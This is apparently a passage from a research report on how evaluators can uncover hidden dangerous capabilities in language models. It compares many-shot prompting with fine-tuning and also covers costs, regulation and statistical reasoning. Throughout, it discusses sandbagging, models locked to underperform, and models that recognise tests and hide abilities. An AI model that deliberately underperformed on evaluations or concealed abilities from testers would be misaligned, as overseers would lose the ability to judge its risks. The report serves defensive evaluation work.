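| The same documents | Draw conclusions about a category after one fact about it | Barely better | Poor |

The near-zero score is well below the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning had made the model favor names that had appeared as answers in the training data, regardless of the description it was given. Ordinary training therefore caused this below-chance score, although such scores can suggest sandbagging.

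Lampinen and colleagues put the whole training set in the prompt where they could. For the largest datasets they used about an eighth of the documents, because the model made worse use of them when the prompt was longer. So in some of these comparisons, prompting did better than fine-tuning with fewer documents. But on some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller version of the model did worse with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense considerably reduced the advantage of prompting.

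The part of the study closest to many-shot elicitation used an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, which the model had to learn from solved examples. Prompting and fine-tuning got the same number of examples. Prompting was generally better with few examples, and its score hardly changed as the number grew. Fine-tuning started lower and improved steadily, as it did on BIG-Bench Hard.

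Neither Mosbach and colleagues nor Ghosh and colleagues found such an advantage for prompting on unfamiliar questions, but their models had to apply the same skill to new inputs. Most of Lampinen and colleagues' tests required the model to use a stored fact in a different direction or combine it with another fact.

More training can close part of the gap. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the facts in a prompt and write out what followed from them, then added these inferences to the training data. Fine-tuning then matched or beat prompting on many of the tests. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) followed up with Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*. They used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to recall relevant facts and reason about them before answering. It then did about as well on syllogisms as a model with all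 the facts in its prompt, but remained far behind on reversals with no indirect route to the answer.

These results give evaluators another reason to suspect that a model got its answers from the prompt. If a demonstration about one chemical reaction contains a fact needed for a test question about another, the model can use that fact more easily from the prompt than from a few training steps. An improvement after light fine-tuning is therefore somewhat better evidence than an improvement from prompting that the model already knew the fact. This is an inference from studies that used invented facts, and none of them tested it on real knowledge that a model was hiding.

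### Why the methods differ

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so the model can use the examples only through operations those weights already support. For classification, one such operation seems to be looking up similar examples. Bertsch and colleagues changed a model's attention so that each example could draw only on others near it, while the test question could draw on all of them, and accuracy stayed nearly the same. The long prompt apparently helped because it held more examples to look up, and the model did not need to combine them into a general rule.

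Looking up similar examples fails on a task such as tracking parity. The model reads a 20-digit string of zeros and ones and states, at each position, whether the count of ones so far is even or odd. Changing the first digit changes every answer, so two similar strings can have entirely different answers. Bornschein and colleagues found that Gemma 2 27B got under 2% of strings right with 300 examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning reached 100% with about 100 examples, and the combined method did so with about 30. There are over a million such strings, so the model must have learned a rule or already had one. An evaluator who used only prompting would have reported that Gemma couldn't do the task.

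Fine-tuning can change the operations a model performs, but each gradient step only makes the training text more probable in the order it was written. Training on a celebrity's name followed by a description makes the description more likely after the name, but does little to make the name more likely after the description. When the same sentence is in the prompt, the model can read both halves and produce either one given the other.

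Training can also use the same examples repeatedly. Each pass starts from the weights left by the one before, so a tenth pass over a solution can still change the model. Ghosh and colleagues allowed up to 50 passes, and the best number ranged from a median of about 8 for Llama 2 to 37 for Llama 3. They also tried repeating the examples in the prompt, but this lowered scores, and the copies took up space that new examples could have filled. An evaluator with few demonstrations is therefore better off repeating them in training but not in the prompt.

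Repeated passes can cause overfitting, in which a model learns features of its training examples that do not hold elsewhere. In Mosbach and colleagues' experiments, models trained to the end usually did poorly on the trick questions for one dataset, although some did well when training stopped earlier. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at something it already did well. After training on translations from less common languages into English, Gemma translated slightly worse than with prompting alone. When fine-tuning gives a worse score than prompting, evaluators should keep the prompted score as a lower bound on the model's ability.

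Long prompts have a different weakness, because models do not always use everything in them. Earlier work cited in *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* found that models can overlook material in the middle. In *MatheMagic* (2025), which tested invented arithmetic rules, GPT-5 improved up to about 32 examples and then levelled off, while Llama 3 8B's performance fell sharply after 128. Ghosh and colleagues got their poorest prompting results when they wrote the grammar in tokens that models had rarely seen in pretraining, while fine-tuning held up much better. Prompting may therefore be a weaker test of tasks that use unusual notation, although neither study tested a dangerous task.

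### What each method costs

Suppose an evaluator has 400 demonstrations of 1,000 tokens each and wants to run 1,000 test questions. Each question needs a prompt with 400,000 tokens of demonstrations, so the model processes 400 million demonstration tokens over the whole test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so the demonstrations would cost $3,200, not counting the questions and answers.

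Most of this cost is avoidable, because providers can store the processed form of a prompt's opening section and charge less each time a customer reuses it. Reading stored text with Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens. Storing text for an hour costs twice the normal input price, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. If the evaluator stores the demonstrations once and finishes within the hour, storage costs $6.40 and the other 999 readings cost about $80.

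| Model | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $3,200 | $86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1,600 | $83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $800 | $82 |

With reuse, the three models cost almost the same because stored text is $0.20 per million tokens for all of them. But reuse requires every prompt to start with the same demonstrations in the same order, so choosing the most similar demonstrations for each question would bring back the full price. Agents are also expensive because the model rereads the demonstrations at every step. Each reading from storage costs 8 cents, so a task with 50 steps costs $4 and 1,000 such tasks cost about $4,000.

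A small fine-tuning run might make ten passes over the same 400 demonstrations, or 4 million tokens in total. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, so the run takes as much computation as reading about 12 million tokens. That is 3% of what the prompt-based test reads without reuse. At Fable 5.2's input price, reading 12 million tokens would cost $96, close to the cost of prompting with reuse. This figure is only a rough guide, because providers set their own prices for training and an evaluator with the weights pays for hardware.

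One fine-tuning run is rarely enough, however. Bornschein and colleagues tried three learning rates, each with five numbers of passes from 1 to 15. Doing the same with these demonstrations would take 99 passes and cost about $950 by the same estimate. After that, the evaluator pays only for the tokens of each test question. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000 if the cost of running the model matters most.

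When a test needs only one answer per question, these cost differences are too small to determine which method to use. If the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning per question, 1,000 answers from Fable 5.2 cost $400 with either method, which is several times what the stored demonstrations cost. Fine-tuning has a meaningful cost advantage when evaluators test agents that take many steps or expect to ask many thousands of questions.

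### Choosing a method

When a prompt has only a few demonstrations, the choice of demonstrations matters. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested prompts with two, four or eight examples, comparing examples that were ambiguous about the rule with examples that pointed more clearly to one rule. The clearer examples gave higher accuracy on both tasks tested, and the difference generally grew with the number of examples. So a few demonstrations that rule out other readings of the task are better than the same number chosen at random.

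The table combines the comparisons on ordinary tasks with the earlier results on models that hide abilities. Chung and colleagues point out that most earlier work on many-shot prompting covered classification, so there is the least evidence for long answers.

| Situation | Method the evidence favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A few good demonstrations | Fine-tuning with examples in the prompt; prompting alone if the evaluator cannot train | Moderate on ordinary tasks, where the combination won at every model size. Untested on hidden abilities. |
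| Hundreds of good demonstrations | Fine-tuning, with a few examples kept in the prompt | Fairly strong on ordinary tasks. Tasks with very many labels are the main exception. |
| Only weak demonstrations | Fine-tuning on them, followed by reinforcement learning | Moderate, from models trained to underperform. No comparison with prompting on equal data. |
| Long answers | Fine-tuning | Moderate. One demonstration often unlocked a locked model, but few studies have tried long prompts of worked solutions against training. |
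| Multiple choice | Neither consistently, so try both | Mixed. Prompted examples worked better on some locked models, and fine-tuning on most models told to underperform. |
| Suspected sandbagging | Fine-tuning on a correct solution to the same task | Moderate for models trained to sandbag, weak for models that might do so on their own. The experiments did not try hundreds of demonstrations in the prompt. |

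## Evaluation practice: what evaluators do and what access they have

An evaluator can choose between prompting and training only if the developer allows both. Many outside evaluators can do little more than send prompts, so many-shot prompting should be most useful to them. Yet leading developers did not include it among the elicitation methods they disclosed for their 2025 models, and the newest international guidance does not mention it.

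### What developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed about their elicitation methods for one model each. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, found no disclosed methods for Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The table shows what it found for the other three. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and a scaffold is software that runs a model in a loop and manages its tools and working notes.

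| Developer and model | Prompting | Tools and scaffolds | Extra attempts or reasoning | Helpful-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Prompts revised after studying failures (CBRN) | Tools in CBRN and cyber tests, scaffold in cyber | Five attempts at long virology tasks; extended reasoning | Yes, in CBRN tests |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Yes, tests not specified | Tools in cyber tests; scaffolds, tests not specified | Twelve attempts at hacking challenges; repeated runs on AI research tasks | Yes, tests not specified |
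| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Open-ended and multi-turn prompts (CBRN and cyber) | Tools in cyber tests; scaffolds in cyber, machine-learning and deception tests | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests, 50 in deception tests | Not listed |

The comparison lists no few-shot or many-shot prompts for any of the eight. Developers may still have used them, because "prompt engineering" can include solved examples and developers don't disclose everything they try. The comparison also stops at 2025, so developers may have worked differently on models released in 2026.

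Demonstrations may have played a larger part in training. Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model, and OpenAI may have included some in its custom training of GPT-5 for these tests.

Developers often leave out details that readers need to interpret a score. In their 2025 review, Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely tested a model both with and without its safety measures. Google reported dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with the measures in place, and Anthropic used a "low-refusal" model without stating how often it refused. OpenAI's report on o1 was the fullest, with results for both versions. If a developer reported a gain from demonstrations, it could come entirely from fewer refusals, so readers would need results for both versions to interpret it.

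### What evaluation bodies recommend

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, summarizes the checklist that the institute's researchers use. The techniques it lists include prompts that encourage planning, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, scaffolds, and having copies of the model criticize one another. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Its researchers are supposed to try every prompting technique that might help. That ought to include demonstrations, but the only technique named there is chain-of-thought reasoning.

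The most recent guidance for outside evaluators is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU. It advises evaluators to revise prompts step by step, adjust how much the model reasons, record every setting they try and state whether safeguards were on. The guidance does not mention demonstrations, although it covers multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and demonstrations have often raised scores on multiple-choice tests. It excludes agent tests and attempts to break safeguards, which explains some of its other omissions.

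The network builds on a draft from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and describes adoption as voluntary.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, recommends that evaluators find out why a model fails on a set of development tasks, fix the main causes by training the model or improving its scaffold, and repeat (METR, 2024). It distinguishes spurious failures, which evaluators may correct even in the final test, from real ones, which they may try to fix only on the development tasks. Demonstrations don't fit this distinction well because one solved example can both correct a formatting error and supply part of the answer, as the tic-tac-toe transcript did for Maple.

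The network's advice on dividing up test questions is useful for many-shot prompting. It suggests setting aside two to five questions for exploration and, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the total for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Solved tuning questions could also serve as demonstrations. With a small test, however, few questions are left for the final score. The auditing game has 78 hacking challenges, so 16 to 23 would remain, and at 50% accuracy the standard error would be 10 to 13 percentage points. An evaluator with so few questions could rotate them, so that each group serves once as the final test while the others supply the demonstrations.

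Neither the network nor the AI Security Institute gives a reason for leaving demonstrations out. Developers can usually train the model or use a helpful-only version, so they have less need for long prompts. Many dangerous-capability tests also involve agents, and expert episodes in the prompt rarely helped the agents Ruoss and colleagues tested. Reasoning models sometimes did worse with one to three demonstrations. These are decent reasons for a developer not to start with many-shot prompting. They are less convincing for an outsider testing specialist knowledge through a public interface, because the evidence on agents comes from older models and the evidence on reasoning models comes from very short prompts.

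### What demonstrations can replace at each level of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three kinds. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the outputs, which may include the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data and a limited view of the model's internals. White-box access adds full use of the internals and training with an objective the evaluator chooses. A developer can offer much of this access through an interface without handing over the weights.

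Evaluators with black-box access may get either the public product or a version with its filters off and no refusal training. These situations are very different, so the table lists them separately.

| Access | What demonstrations can replace | What they cannot replace |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Light fine-tuning that would show the model the task and format | A helpful-only model, or training that undoes a lock or unlearning |
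| Interface with safeguards off | The same, and more reliably, because refusals and filters interfere less | Training, if the model ignores the examples or needs many passes over them |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Little, though a few in each training prompt improve the results | Control over the training objective, or inspection of the model's internals |
| Full weights | Little, though prompting remains a cheap first test | Automated searches and other methods that use the internals |

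A method that requires more access to the model can work worse than prompting. In *The Elicitation Game*, another study of password-locked models, fine-tuning worked best and few-shot prompting worked "okay", but activation steering, which requires access to the model's internals, was not effective.

An evaluator limited to prompts should still ask for access to earlier versions of the model, which Charnock and colleagues class as black-box access. In the auditing game, gains from prompting were informative only when the researchers compared a model with its original version. An earlier version could serve the same purpose if it is about as capable and the evaluator has reason to trust it.

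Log-probabilities would also make long prompts more informative, because they show how likely the model was to produce each word, even when it produced another. Under the Bayesian law with prior odds of one in a million, P₊ = 0.8, P₋ = 0.001 and K = 0.05, the probability of the correct answer would rise about tenfold after 28 demonstrations, but only to about 1%. An evaluator who only counted correct answers would probably miss this rise and might stop, although the probability would reach about 40% by the 41st demonstration. Log-probabilities work best for short answers, because a correct solution to a long problem can take many forms.

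Developers have a security reason to withhold log-probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's design. Charnock and colleagues think technical and legal safeguards could probably control such risks.

### Practical obstacles

A prompt full of solutions to dangerous problems is more likely to set off an input filter than a single question. Suppose a filter flags 1% of demonstrations and blocks any prompt that contains a flagged demonstration. A random set of 100 demonstrations would get through about 37% of the time, and a set of 400 about 2% of the time. The evaluator could remove the flagged demonstrations, but they may be the ones closest to the dangerous task.

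Filters can also distort the curve. If longer prompts trigger more blocks, accuracy will seem to fall as demonstrations are added, unless the evaluator counts blocked requests separately, as Jin and colleagues did. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) reports that most developers were not open enough about their filters or about changes between model versions. An evaluator may therefore be unable to tell whether a result changed because of the prompt or because the developer changed the service.

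Mozilla found that developers may suspend the accounts of researchers who test their models, and that few developers have a sufficient appeals process. A researcher who sends hundreds of worked examples of a dangerous task looks much like an attacker. Getting the developer's permission first makes sense, but it gives the developer some control over what outsiders can test.

The context window may be smaller than advertised. The international network warns that companies serving the same model can offer different context lengths, and that some run it in a degraded form. Before starting a long run, the evaluator can ask the model a question whose answer appears only in the first demonstration. If the model can't answer it, the beginning of the prompt may not have reached the model.

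The format of the demonstrations depends on the interface too. For a chat model, a natural format is an invented conversation in which the model has answered every earlier question correctly. A chat website lets users write only their own messages, so the evaluator has to paste all the solved examples into one of them. The model can then detect that somebody else wrote the answers, which could make the prompt less effective against sandbagging. Programming interfaces often accept invented model turns, but they may not let the evaluator write the reasoning before an answer.

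The largest obstacle is probably getting enough examples. If an expert needs two hours to write and check one solution, 400 solutions take 800 hours, which is four weeks of full-time work for five experts. Outside evaluators often have far less time with a model. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluator Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

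But evaluators can write demonstrations before they get access and reuse them on the next model, whereas they have to repeat fine-tuning for each model. For an institute that tests every major release, this advantage of many-shot prompting makes 800 hours of work easier to justify.

Evaluators can reuse their examples only if the examples stay out of training data. Every many-shot prompt sends the evaluator's solutions to the company whose model is being tested. If the company trains on them, later models could memorize the answers or learn to refuse prompts in that format, and the evaluator may have no way to tell.

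### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code on testing.

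The Code requires signatories to use elicitation that is at least "state-of-the-art" and that minimizes the risks of missing an ability and being deceived by the model, including through sandbagging. Its examples of what to adjust are fine-tuning, prompt engineering, tools, scaffolds and test-time computation. It does not mention demonstrations.

A stronger argument for using many-shot prompts comes from another clause, which requires signatories to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. Many-shot prompting requires only access to the public interface and no skill in machine learning. An attacker could easily try it on tasks with public solved examples, such as many hacking challenges, and a developer who hasn't tried it will struggle to show that it has matched the attacker. The argument is weaker where good examples are scarce.

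Signatories must also give their evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internals and the version with the fewest safety measures. Teams must have enough time (the Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases) and enough engineering support to find software errors and refusals that lower scores. The same standards apply to the independent evaluators whom signatories must normally bring in. Signatories may not store or analyse these evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, which gives their demonstrations some protection.

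The duty to use outside evaluators has two exceptions. One applies when a signatory searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The other applies when a model is similar to one already judged safe, scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and has no known difference that would make it riskier. A model with a hidden ability could therefore qualify for the second exception and skip the outside test that might have found the ability, unless the developer's own elicitation had already revealed it.

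The Code does not define how much access is adequate. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching access to the stakes: prompts alone for a minor update, fine-tuning and more information for a large jump in ability, and white-box access when the decision to release depends on the result. Under this scheme, outside evaluators would rely on demonstrations alone mainly for minor updates. In practice, they have often had little more than prompts for major releases too.

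The European Commission's AI Office could enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office can demand documents and obtain access to models for evaluation, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

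Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI developers, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for advice on "embedded evaluations". If embedded teams could use helpful-only models and fine-tuning, they would need many-shot prompts much less than outside evaluators do now.

Developers still decide most of the details of their evaluations. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* concludes that the rules leave them considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks, which makes results hard to compare. For example, two developers could both report that a model lacks an ability, one after trying a few prompts and the other after weeks of training.

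In the US, the NIST practices are voluntary. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have required reasonable care to prevent critical harms, but Bowen and colleagues note that it did not explicitly require tests with and without safety measures.

### Publishing the methods

The case for secrecy is stronger for many-shot prompting than for most elicitation methods, because the prompt is a collection of expert solutions to dangerous problems. Anyone who obtained it could learn from the solutions or use them on another model. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities by more than 100 participants from 11 countries, also calls for keeping evaluation resources secure so that developers can't game them. A developer that knew the exact prompt could train its model to perform badly when given that prompt, as the red team did with Cedar's few-shot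 prompts.

An outsider can't judge a claim that a model lacks an ability without knowing how hard the evaluator tried to find it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, but that no one requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The decision to stop matters a great deal in many-shot prompting, because an evaluator who reports that demonstrations brought no improvement may have tried five examples or 1,000.

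Song and colleagues list risk evaluations among the areas where competing companies might gain from sharing their work, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. The AI Security Institute also calls for places where evaluators can exchange methods and results responsibly.

Evaluators can avoid much of this conflict by publishing the procedure and keeping the solutions private. A useful public account would give the number of demonstrations, who wrote them, how the evaluator chose and ordered them, the score at each prompt length, the results of any controls and the share of requests that filters blocked. These details would give an attacker little help, since the basic technique has been public since at least 2024. Jin and colleagues took a similar approach, releasing their framework, scores and scripts openly but keeping the dual-use prompts and answers under controlled access.

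The public would still have to trust that the private demonstrations were correct and relevant. Bowen and colleagues suggest that when security prevents full publication, companies should give the detailed methods and results to government bodies, such as the AI safety institutes, to check independently. For many-shot prompting, companies would have to include the demonstrations, because a model given mediocre solutions could show the same flat curve as a model that lacks the ability.

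## What a failed search shows about a missing ability

A failed search lowers the probability that a model has a hidden ability. The size of the drop depends on the search's sensitivity, which is the probability that the search finds an ability when the model has it.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden ability, and a 60% chance that the search would find the ability if it exists. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the ability, and the search would find it in 120 of them. The search would fail on the other 80 and on the 800 models without the ability. After a failed search, the chance that the model has the ability is therefore 80 in 880, or about 9%.

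A second, independent method of equal power would find the ability in 48 of the remaining 80 models. Of the 832 models in which neither method found the ability, 32 would still have it, or about 4%. If both methods fail on the same 80 models, that share stays at 9%, however carefully the evaluator runs the second method.

The starting chance that the model has the ability is a judgement, and it affects the result. If it is 50%, the same failed search leaves a 29% chance. A failed search must have a sensitivity of about 96% to lower the chance from 20% to 1%.

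Sensitivity also depends on how strong the hidden ability is. In the statistical model from Bova and colleagues, the probability that testing misses an AI model past a danger threshold shrinks exponentially with the AI model's distance past it, if the tests are equally good over that range. A search is therefore most likely to miss AI models that have only just become dangerous. For example, a search that finds 60% of AI models at some distance past the threshold would find 84% at twice that distance and 37% at half.

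### Methods that fail on the same models

Two methods can miss the same hidden abilities even if neither method affects the other, because some abilities are harder to find by any method. Suppose that 160 of the 200 models score low because they misread the task or refuse, and 40 underperform on purpose, which should worry evaluators more. Each method finds the hidden ability in 70% of the first group and 20% of the second, which is still 60% overall. After one failed search, deliberate underperformers make up 40% of the missed cases, up from 20%. After two, they make up 64%, and the chance that a model has a hidden ability is 4.8%, instead of the 3.8% it would be if the two methods failed independently.

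Niyigaba and colleagues tried several methods on the same models, which provides the best evidence on whether prompting and fine-tuning fail together. In the table, an ability counts as found if accuracy reached 50%, twice what guessing would give. Scores for the models told to underperform are from MMLU, and exclude GPT-OSS-20B, which scored 47% even when told to do badly.

| Test model | Five examples | Prefill | LoRA fine-tuning |
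|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B, told to underperform | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Qwen3-32B, told to underperform | Found | Found | Found |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to underperform | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Password lock, base | Found | Found | Missed |
| Password lock, instruct | Found | Found | Missed |
| Circuit-broken, base | Missed | Found | Found |
| Circuit-broken, instruct | Missed | Missed | Missed |

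Prefill and LoRA each found four of the seven abilities, but LoRA found three of the four that the examples missed, while prefill found only one. The examples also found two of the three abilities that LoRA missed. So examples seem to fail mostly where other prompts fail, and fine-tuning seems closer to an independent method.

Seven models from one study are very weak evidence, and the 50% cut-off is arbitrary. But the pattern fits the Bayesian account, in which fine-tuning can remove a lock that no number of examples in the prompt can remove.

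Nobody has run this comparison with hundreds of examples. A many-shot prompt is probably most similar to a few-shot prompt, so an evaluator who has already tried five examples shouldn't count trying 500 as an independent second search. The exception would be a model whose score starts to rise only after many examples, which the Bayesian law allows.

Prompting and fine-tuning also share one cause of failure, which is bad demonstrations, so their agreement means little if the evaluator's solutions are mediocre.

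### Estimating sensitivity on test models

An evaluator can estimate the search's sensitivity by running the whole search on models with known hidden abilities and counting how many it finds. The people running the search should not know which models have hidden abilities. The test should also include models that lack the ability, to measure false alarms.

Measuring a search's sensitivity takes many test models. If a search finds 6 of 10 planted abilities, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 26% to 88%. If a model had a 20% chance of having the ability before the search, a failed search would lower that chance to somewhere between 3% and 16%. Showing with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 95% takes 59 successes in a row.

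The bigger problem is that a method's sensitivity to one kind of hiding is little evidence of its sensitivity to another. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tested a method that requires access to a model's internals. It compares the model's activations when it answers honestly and when it underperforms, then sets the activations along the direction of difference to their honest value. On eleven password-locked models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning did about as well.

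An evaluator who stopped there would report a sensitivity near 100%. But when Le and colleagues applied the difference direction from models told to underperform to password-locked models, recovery was about zero. On a lock strengthened with circuit breaking, their method slightly lowered accuracy, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%.

The result also depends on how the evaluator scores answers. Le and colleagues tested the method on a circuit-broken model that other researchers had released. It seemed to recover 89% of the lost accuracy when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and actual recovery was 35%. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could guide someone through a dangerous task should measure sensitivity on written answers.

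There is no comparable estimate for many-shot prompting, even on simple locks. One would be useful, because a search that fails on simple locks can hardly be trusted on anything harder. But a high estimate would apply only to models that hide abilities in similar ways, which may not include models that underperform strategically.

### Models that recognize a test

If a model underperforms only when it classifies its input as a test, its hidden abilities will be harder to elicit with a prompt that looks very much like a test, such as 300 solved questions in one template.

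No published study seems to vary the number of examples and measure how often models recognize a test. The nearest evidence concerns format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a classifier on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chat. When a language model rewrote ordinary user requests in benchmark format, the classifier labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in an academic tone had almost no effect. A second classifier, trained on data that separated format from purpose, mislabelled only 7% of the requests in benchmark format, so the first had mostly learned to detect the format.

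However, the classifier flagged only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites before Devbunova removed answers that had accidentally been included in some of the rewritten questions. Solved questions may therefore look less like a test than unsolved ones. This is only weak evidence about many-shot prompts, because they end with a question that still needs an answer.

Disguising the format probably helps less with larger models. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models whether a prompt was a test and why. Models under 5 billion parameters cited format or artificial-looking details over 90% of the time. At around 12 billion parameters, this fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved remembering a benchmark or working out the prompt's purpose. Removing test-like wording changed the verdict for 47–60%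 of prompts in the smallest models and 39–48% in the larger ones.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the ability to detect tests grows steadily with model size. A sensitivity estimate from a 7-billion-parameter test model may therefore be too high for a frontier model. A model's failure to mention a test is also weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), models that don't write out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1% of the time, but their behavior doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of it.

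A model that recognizes a test is more likely to hide an ability only if it has some reason to do badly on tests, and most models probably don't. As a precaution, evaluators can write their own demonstrations instead of taking them from public benchmarks, and present some of them as ordinary work. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists other cues to avoid, including evaluation jargon, tools for submitting answers and unusually formal exchanges.

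The missing experiment would take relatively few resources. Researchers could ask the same question after 0, 10, 100 and 500 examples, presenting it both in a benchmark template and as a record of ordinary work. They could then apply a classifier like Devbunova's second one.

### False alarms and the best of many prompts

The calculation so far excludes false positives. If the search instead reports the ability in 10% of models that lack it, a failed search still leaves about a 10% chance that the model has the ability. But of the 1,000 models, the search now flags 120 that have the ability and 80 that don't, so a positive result is right only 60% of the time.

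Trying many prompts can easily create false alarms. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of 20 independent scores will on average be about 9 points too high, even if all 20 prompts are equally good. If the evaluator had set the threshold for having the ability at 60%, at least one of the 20 prompts would reach it about 44% of the time.

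If the prompts share the same questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation falls to just under 5 points. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured the effect on a task of detecting toxic comments about eight groups of people, using the lowest accuracy for any group as the score. The best of 36 prompts scored 1.9 points higher than the original. They resampled the test questions, which preserves the correlations, and calculated that chance alone would produce an average gain of 2.7 points.

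*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found that when researchers used between 8 and 256 questions to pick the best of several prompts, the chosen prompt's score was inflated by about as much as a simple model of noise predicts.

Rerunning the winning prompt on new questions removes this bias. In the example above, that prompt would average 50% on new questions, and it would score 60% or higher on a set of 100 only about 3% of the time.

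Adjusting the winning score with a formula is less reliable. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) compared leaderboard winners' scores on the tasks used to select them with their scores on other tasks. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, the winner scored 0.96 points higher on the selection tasks, and a correction reduced this excess to 0.11. On a test of telecom customer service, the correction turned an excess of 0.22 into a shortfall of 0.41.

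If questions are scarce, the evaluator can split them repeatedly. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use some of the questions to find a shortlist of prompts, then freeze the shortlist. They split the remaining questions in two many times, each time using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them. The result is the average score over all the splits.

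With their default weights, a prompt that scores 20 percentage points higher than another gets only about 22% more weight, so the result is close to an average over the shortlist. To elicit the highest score a model can reach, an evaluator should instead give nearly all the weight to the best prompt.

An evaluator also can't find the best prompt on one model and assume it will work on another. In Marchenko and Somov's study, four prompts clearly helped Gemma 3 12B with the group it had originally handled worst, but none clearly helped either of two other models, and some did harm. The evaluator has to repeat the search on each model, including each test model used to estimate sensitivity.

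### Telling recovered ability from taught ability

A gain that also appears on new questions is real, but the examples may have taught the model the task instead of revealing an ability it already had. Four controls help distinguish between these explanations.

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from another domain | If the gain remains, the examples did not supply facts about the task | If the gain disappears, the examples may have taught the task, or the model may be hiding only this one ability |
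| Scrambled answers | If the gain disappears, the examples did more than show the format | Whether the correct answers revived an ability or taught one |
| Test answers that appear nowhere in the examples | If the gain remains, the model did not simply copy answers | Whether it learned a method from the examples |
| The same prompt given to a weaker model | If the weaker model gains nothing, the prompt does not hand the ability to any model that reads it | Whether a stronger model learned more from the same prompt |

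Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning a locked model on one area of mathematics unlocked others, which makes the first control more promising. Whether examples in a prompt do the same is untested.

Copying is a practical risk in long prompts. *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), which tests whether models can analyse measurements from condensed-matter physics, uses prompts with about 100,000 tokens of examples. In early trials, models sometimes repeated an example's answer instead of working out the new one. The researchers made sure that no test answer matched an earlier example's answer, so copying could not raise the score. For a task with several actions, the evaluator also has to vary the situation, as Maple's copied tic-tac-toe moves showed.

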